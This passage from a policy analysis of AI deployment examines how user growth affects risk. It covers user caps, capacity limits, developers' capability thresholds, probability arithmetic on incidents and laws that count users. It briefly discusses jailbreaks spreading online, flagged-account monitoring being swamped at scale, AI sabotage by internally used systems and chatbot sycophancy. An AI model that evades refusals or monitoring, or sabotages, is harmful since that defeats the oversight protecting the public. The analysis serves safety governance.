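The reviews can also delay a launch. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with the nonprofit's control of the company.

The three stages are less useful when demand jumps, because the public release stage covers a product with 10,000 users as well as one with a billion. OpenAI limits some cybersecurity and biology tools to vetted professionals. For its other products, the newspaper describes no further review when they reach a particular number of users.

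### Ways to slow growth, and their costs

A developer can limit any of the three factors that make up exposure. Closing sign-ups at a fixed total caps the number of users, a daily message limit reduces conversations per user, and Fable's filters reduce the share of conversations that involve dangerous subjects.

A user cap is the most direct protection against a forecast that is too low. The developer can base it on how many flagged conversations its safety staff can review. If filters flag one conversation in 10,000 and staff can review 1,000 a day, the service can handle 10 million conversations a day before unreviewed cases accumulate. But the cap has to include people who reach the model through other companies' apps, or a product like OpenClaw could bypass it. A cap also denies the product to people who would benefit, and some of them may turn to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

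Invitations don't necessarily keep growth slow, and in Sora's case scarcity may have made the app more interesting. Invited friends also resemble the people who invited them, so the developer learns less about everyone else.

A developer can use a waiting list to estimate how many people want the product before letting them in, which is what OpenAI most needed to know in November 2022. Choosing people from the list at random would give a more varied group than admitting the keenest first, but the group would still differ from the wider public because everyone on the list has heard of the product and signed up. A long list can also attract publicity and bring in more people.

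Per-user limits are easy to adjust and mainly affect heavy users. They could help with harms that build up over many conversations, such as emotional dependence, but they don't prevent a single dangerous answer. People can also get around them by opening several accounts.

All these measures take time, and smaller steps take longer. Suppose a developer wants to go from 10,000 users to 10 million and needs a week to review each stage. Tenfold steps would take three weeks, but each expansion could produce about 30 harmful cases that the stage before had missed. Doubling the number of users each week would take ten weeks, but the developer could expect no more than about six such cases per expansion. These figures assume that reviewers notice every case and that new users behave like earlier ones, so the real numbers could be much higher.

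The pressure to expand is strongest when a launch is going well. Solaiman and colleagues list competition as a reason developers release faster and more widely. A developer can resist some of this pressure by setting out in advance the conditions for letting in more people, what would make it stop, and who decides. For example, it could automatically close sign-ups if demand exceeded its plan and keep them closed until a review was complete.

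Written conditions can't cover a problem nobody has thought of, and OpenAI's launch tests did not cover sycophancy. So the developer also has to let experienced testers stop an expansion without numbers to support them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving some of this authority to a neutral board, which would choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. A board would probably decide more slowly, which matters if a product needs frequent updates.

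### Computing power as an accidental limit

Developers have often slowed access unintentionally because they lacked computing power. For example, full servers in early 2023 and limits on free image generation in 2025 restricted access to ChatGPT.

It isn't always clear whether a company is restricting a release for safety or because it lacks computing power. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that skeptics thought Anthropic had restricted Mythos because it couldn't handle the demand. Anthropic said its only motive was safety. Its offer of $100 million in free usage to Glasswing and other participants doesn't settle the question. A company short of computing power had little reason to give usage away, but the amount was only about 0.2% of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in late May.

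The later release of Fable 5 doesn't show which explanation is right either. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of its prices for Mythos Preview. It had built new safeguards by then, but it may also have found a cheaper way to run the model or obtained more chips. A public estimate of how many users Anthropic could have served in April would help distinguish these explanations.

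Capacity shortages have probably kept more people from using AI products than safety policies have, because the shortages affected services that millions of people were already trying to use. But safety policies have caused some of the longest delays, such as nine months for the largest GPT-2 model and nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos and the release of Fable. Anthropic kept Mythos from people who might misuse it, whereas capacity shortages block users regardless of their intentions.

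A chip shortage can also end without any safety review. OpenAI, for example, loosened ChatGPT Work's usage limits within days of a launch that strained its capacity. A developer that relies on scarce chips to keep growth manageable may lose that limit just when demand is rising fastest.

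## Safety commitments triggered by capability

Since 2023, the largest AI developers have published safety commitments that apply only to dangerous models, whereas a chip shortage holds back all models. The developer names an ability that could do great harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, or is close enough that the developer can't rule it out, the developer has to add safeguards. The level of ability that triggers this requirement is called a capability threshold.

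OpenAI's Astra model crossed a capability threshold in 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 7, said that the unreleased model had performed so well in recent tests that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence. According to its *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if given the right tools and access. OpenAI classified Astra as critical, the first of its models to reach that level, without considering how many people were likely to use it. The classification required stronger safeguards.

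### What triggers a new assessment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI applied to Astra, sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

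OpenAI's framework lists examples of deployments it covers, including "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as releasing the weights or adding significant new features, if the change means that OpenAI's earlier reports on the model no longer reasonably apply. Letting a chatbot run commands on a user's computer would probably count. Adding a plain chat page probably wouldn't, because OpenAI already estimates what a skilled attacker could get out of the model by testing it with the best available tools and settings and with almost all refusals removed. An interface that helps beginners would not change the result. The examples don't include a price cut or a free tier. In doubtful cases, a group of OpenAI's leaders decides whether the framework applies.

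Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies mainly on scheduled reports. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analyzed, or if a model used inside the company poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones.

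A new interface or a free tier would not trigger a separate analysis, and added tools would trigger one only if Anthropic decided they amounted to a significantly more capable model. The next regular report would still cover the product, but it could be six months away, and a release can gain a million users in five days.

Anthropic labels its list "capability or usage threshold". The usage part concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Such systems could carry out sabotage that later has catastrophic consequences. Anthropic expects this to apply first to AI used inside AI companies. A system with a few hundred users could therefore meet the threshold, while a recipe chatbot with 100 million users would not, because it lacks that access.

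The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. Google regularly tests its most powerful models for signs that they are approaching one, as well as models that seem to show an exceptional jump in ability. These triggers depend on what a model can do, so a cheaper subscription would not set one off.

| Change to an existing model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
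|---|---|---|---|
| New chat page or app | In the next regular report | Only if it counts as a significant new feature | No |
| Added tools | Sooner only if the model becomes significantly more capable | Probably | Only if they reveal much greater ability |
| Price cut or free tier | In the next regular report | Not among the examples | No |
| Ten times as many users | In the next regular report | Not among the examples | No |

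OpenAI comes closer to a trigger based on use in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its risk report if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example it gives is that the model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's other systems, has materially increased risk. A surge in users could qualify. However, when OpenAI checks every six months whether a report needs updating, it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, so someone at the company would have to notice the surge and decide that it mattered.

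These rules would have made little difference to ChatGPT in 2022. GPT-3.5 was far below every threshold, and OpenAI had already judged that the chatbot posed no completely new risk because it was already selling access to the model. The rules also bind only the companies that wrote them, so they did not require an assessment from the independent programmer who released OpenClaw.

The commitments have also become less strict. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would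 set the pace. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the critical threshold, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### One chance in ten million

A model can become more dangerous to society without becoming more capable. Suppose each user has a one-in-ten-million chance, p, of causing a serious incident in a year, and that users act independently. With N users, the chance of at least one incident is:

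1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

| Users | Expected incidents a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |

A capability test would give the same result however many people used the product. A developer might reasonably accept a 1% risk of an incident for a product with 100,000 users, then make the product free without reassessing the risk. If the product grew to 100 million users, keeping the risk at 1% would require safeguards that made each user a thousand times less likely to cause an incident.

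The developer is also unlikely to know p, the chance of an incident per user per year, while the release is still small. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in ten million, about 30 million people would have to use the release for a year without a single incident.

The assumption that users act independently matters a great deal, because a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's refusals) can spread online and raise the risk from everyone at once. Suppose a jailbreak has a 1% chance of spreading, that each user would then have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an incident, and that otherwise nobody would cause one. The average risk per user is still one in ten million. Growing from 100,000 users to 100 million would raise the chance of at least one incident only from about 0.6% to 1%, but if the jailbreak did spread, there would be about a thousand incidents instead of about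 one.

### Attackers who would come anyway

The calculation also treats all users as equally dangerous. Even without a free, easy-to-use chat page, someone planning a mass killing would probably learn to use an API, pay for a subscription or steal an account. Most people who arrive when a product becomes free only want help with tasks such as homework or email.

Suppose 100 people would try to use a certain model for a catastrophic attack, and 80 of them already do so when it has 100,000 users. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 7.7%. When the model has 100 million users, all 100 attackers have found it, and the chance is 9.5%. A thousandfold increase in users has raised the risk by about a quarter. If the developer had instead improved the model so that each of the original 80 attackers had a one-in-a-hundred chance, the risk would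 have risen to 55%.

The companies have good reason to concentrate on capability when the concern is attacks by skilled and determined people. OpenAI's framework is about harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

The argument is weaker for less skilled attackers. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and some of them might never have tried an API. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it argued that a universal jailbreak was a more likely route to a biological or chemical attack than an employee stealing the model, because its threat models for such an attack involved "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". Anthropic therefore assumed that reach mattered even for some of the gravest harms.

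A surge in users also makes attackers harder to find. OpenAI's framework lists usage monitoring as a possible safeguard, with automatic filters and human reviewers catching malicious users before they do too much harm. Suppose the filters flag every attacker but also one innocent user in 10,000. With 100,000 users, they flag 80 attackers and 10 innocent people. With 100 million users, they flag 100 attackers and 10,000 innocent people, so only 1% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. Reviewers who could previously investigate every case now have more than a hundred times as many, and may miss the attackers among them.

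Even under rules that cover only catastrophic risks, the best argument for reassessing a popular model is probably that the original assessment may have relied on reviewers who can no longer keep up. If it did, it is out of date even though the model hasn't changed.

### Harms from ordinary use

Emotional dependence and persuasion can occur without an attacker, when people use a product as intended, so the number of people affected tends to grow with the number of users. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

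None of the three frameworks has a threshold for emotional dependence. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Dependence usually builds gradually and people can recover from it, so it would probably fail the last test, however many people it affected. OpenAI says it studies its models' effects on emotional well-being separately from the framework. Anthropic similarly addresses non-catastrophic harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

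Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI removed persuasion, one of its original categories, in April 2025. OpenAI argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. The company still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a response from society did not excuse OpenAI from tracking the danger itself.

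The old threshold would not have helped much with a sudden rise in use, because its critical level required a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. A far weaker effect could matter if it reached enough people. If a chatbot's slant changed the vote of one user in a thousand, it would change 100 votes among 100,000 users and 100,000 votes among 100 million. That many votes could decide a close national election, but a test on a few hundred volunteers would probably not detect the effect.

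Some of the companies' rules now cover manipulation again. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing before release. Monitoring after release is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on how people use a model, but OpenAI would find a problem only after people had begun to encounter it.

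### Laws that count users

The European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act and California's AI Transparency Act impose extra duties on services that reach a certain number of users. Draft rules that China's internet regulator proposed in December 2025 would do the same for chatbots that imitate human personalities.

| Law | Reach threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Regulators presume that the model has wide reach |
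| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Yearly risk assessments and outside audits, once the European Commission designates the service |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Security assessment |
| California AI Transparency Act | More than 1 million monthly users | Free tool for detecting the system's output, and marks on generated images, video and sound |

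The AI Act uses reach as one of several factors in deciding whether a model poses a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses such a risk, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computation this way, based on criteria in Annex XIII that include test results, the tools the model can use and its number of users. The annex lists both business users and registered individuals but sets a figure only for business users, so a free app could spread to millions of homes without passing any fixed user limit.

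The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines, and a chatbot is not obviously either. But ChatGPT can search the web, so OpenAI has published European user figures for that feature. It reported an average of 11.2 million monthly users for the six months to October 2024, 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, and 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. Between the last two reports, the feature went from just under the Act's threshold of 45 million users to more than two and a half times that number. In early 2026, the Commission was still considering whether to designate it.

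Even if the Commission decided at once, this law's duties could begin more than a year after a surge. Suppose a new service gains 100 million European users in its first month and keeps them. Its six-month average passes 45 million in the third month. Companies have to publish their figures only every six months, so that average might not appear until the ninth month, although the Commission can ask for newer figures sooner. Once designated, the service has four months to comply.

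China's draft reduces this delay in two ways. Its threshold of 100,000 monthly users is low enough that a company would reach it early in a surge. The draft also requires a security assessment when a company launches a human-like service or adds human-like features, regardless of user numbers. It addresses emotional dependence directly, for example by requiring services to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

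California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and adds duties for developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a poor measure of reach when a product is free. OpenAI's revenue didn't pass $500 million until 2023. Even if the law had existed and GPT-3.5 had been large enough to fall under it, the extra duties would have begun in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's launch.

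Another California law, on companion chatbots, avoids the problem by having no minimum size. From their first user onward, operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. That works for a safeguard a small company can afford, but requiring outside audits would be hard to justify without a minimum size.

### Combining the two triggers

The dangers that developers worry about most still depend on capability, and recent industry proposals reflect this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), suggests five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. None of these headings refers to the number of users. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*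 (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety measures could keep up with development. Such a pause can stop a more dangerous model from reaching the public, but it doesn't prevent a surge in the use of an older one, as happened with ChatGPT.

Other proposals give more weight to reach. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by academics for the state's governor in 2025, discussed thresholds based on a developer's size, a model's training cost, its performance and its effects, including how many people use it. It warned against relying on only one kind. The Digital Services Act already combines two of them, requiring large platforms to assess their risks every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. If the same rule applied to a popular chatbot, it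 could cover new tools or a new companion mode even if the model had not changed.

A combined trigger could also use forecasts, so that it takes effect before a surge. Suppose a law required a risk assessment for any release with more than a 10% chance of passing a million users in its first week. It would cover the invented chatbot, which has a 16% chance of doing so, given a median forecast of 100,000 users and a typical error of a factor of ten. A rule based only on the developer's best guess would miss it. Companies would have a reason to report low forecasts or narrow ranges, so a regulator would need to check their forecasts against similar past launches.

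A simpler rule, which needs no forecast, would require the developer to state how many users each assessment assumed and to review the assessment when the actual number was ten times as high. OpenAI already promises to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold, and a number of users could be one of them. If the rule began at 100,000 users, a product would need only three reviews by the time it reached 100 million. These reviews could be short because the developer would not have to repeat its capability tests. It would recalculate the expected number of incidents and check whether its reviewers could still handle the flagged accounts.

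An advantage of this rule is that it relies on something companies already count, while dangerous capabilities are harder to measure. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. It also disclosed in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

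User counts can also be misleading, as the differing estimates for ChatGPT's first months showed, but a tenfold increase would be clear under most definitions of a user. A more serious problem is that developers don't directly see the people who use their models through other companies' products. Their contracts would have to require API customers to tell them about sudden growth, such as gaining a million users. For a model with downloadable weights, nobody could keep a complete count.
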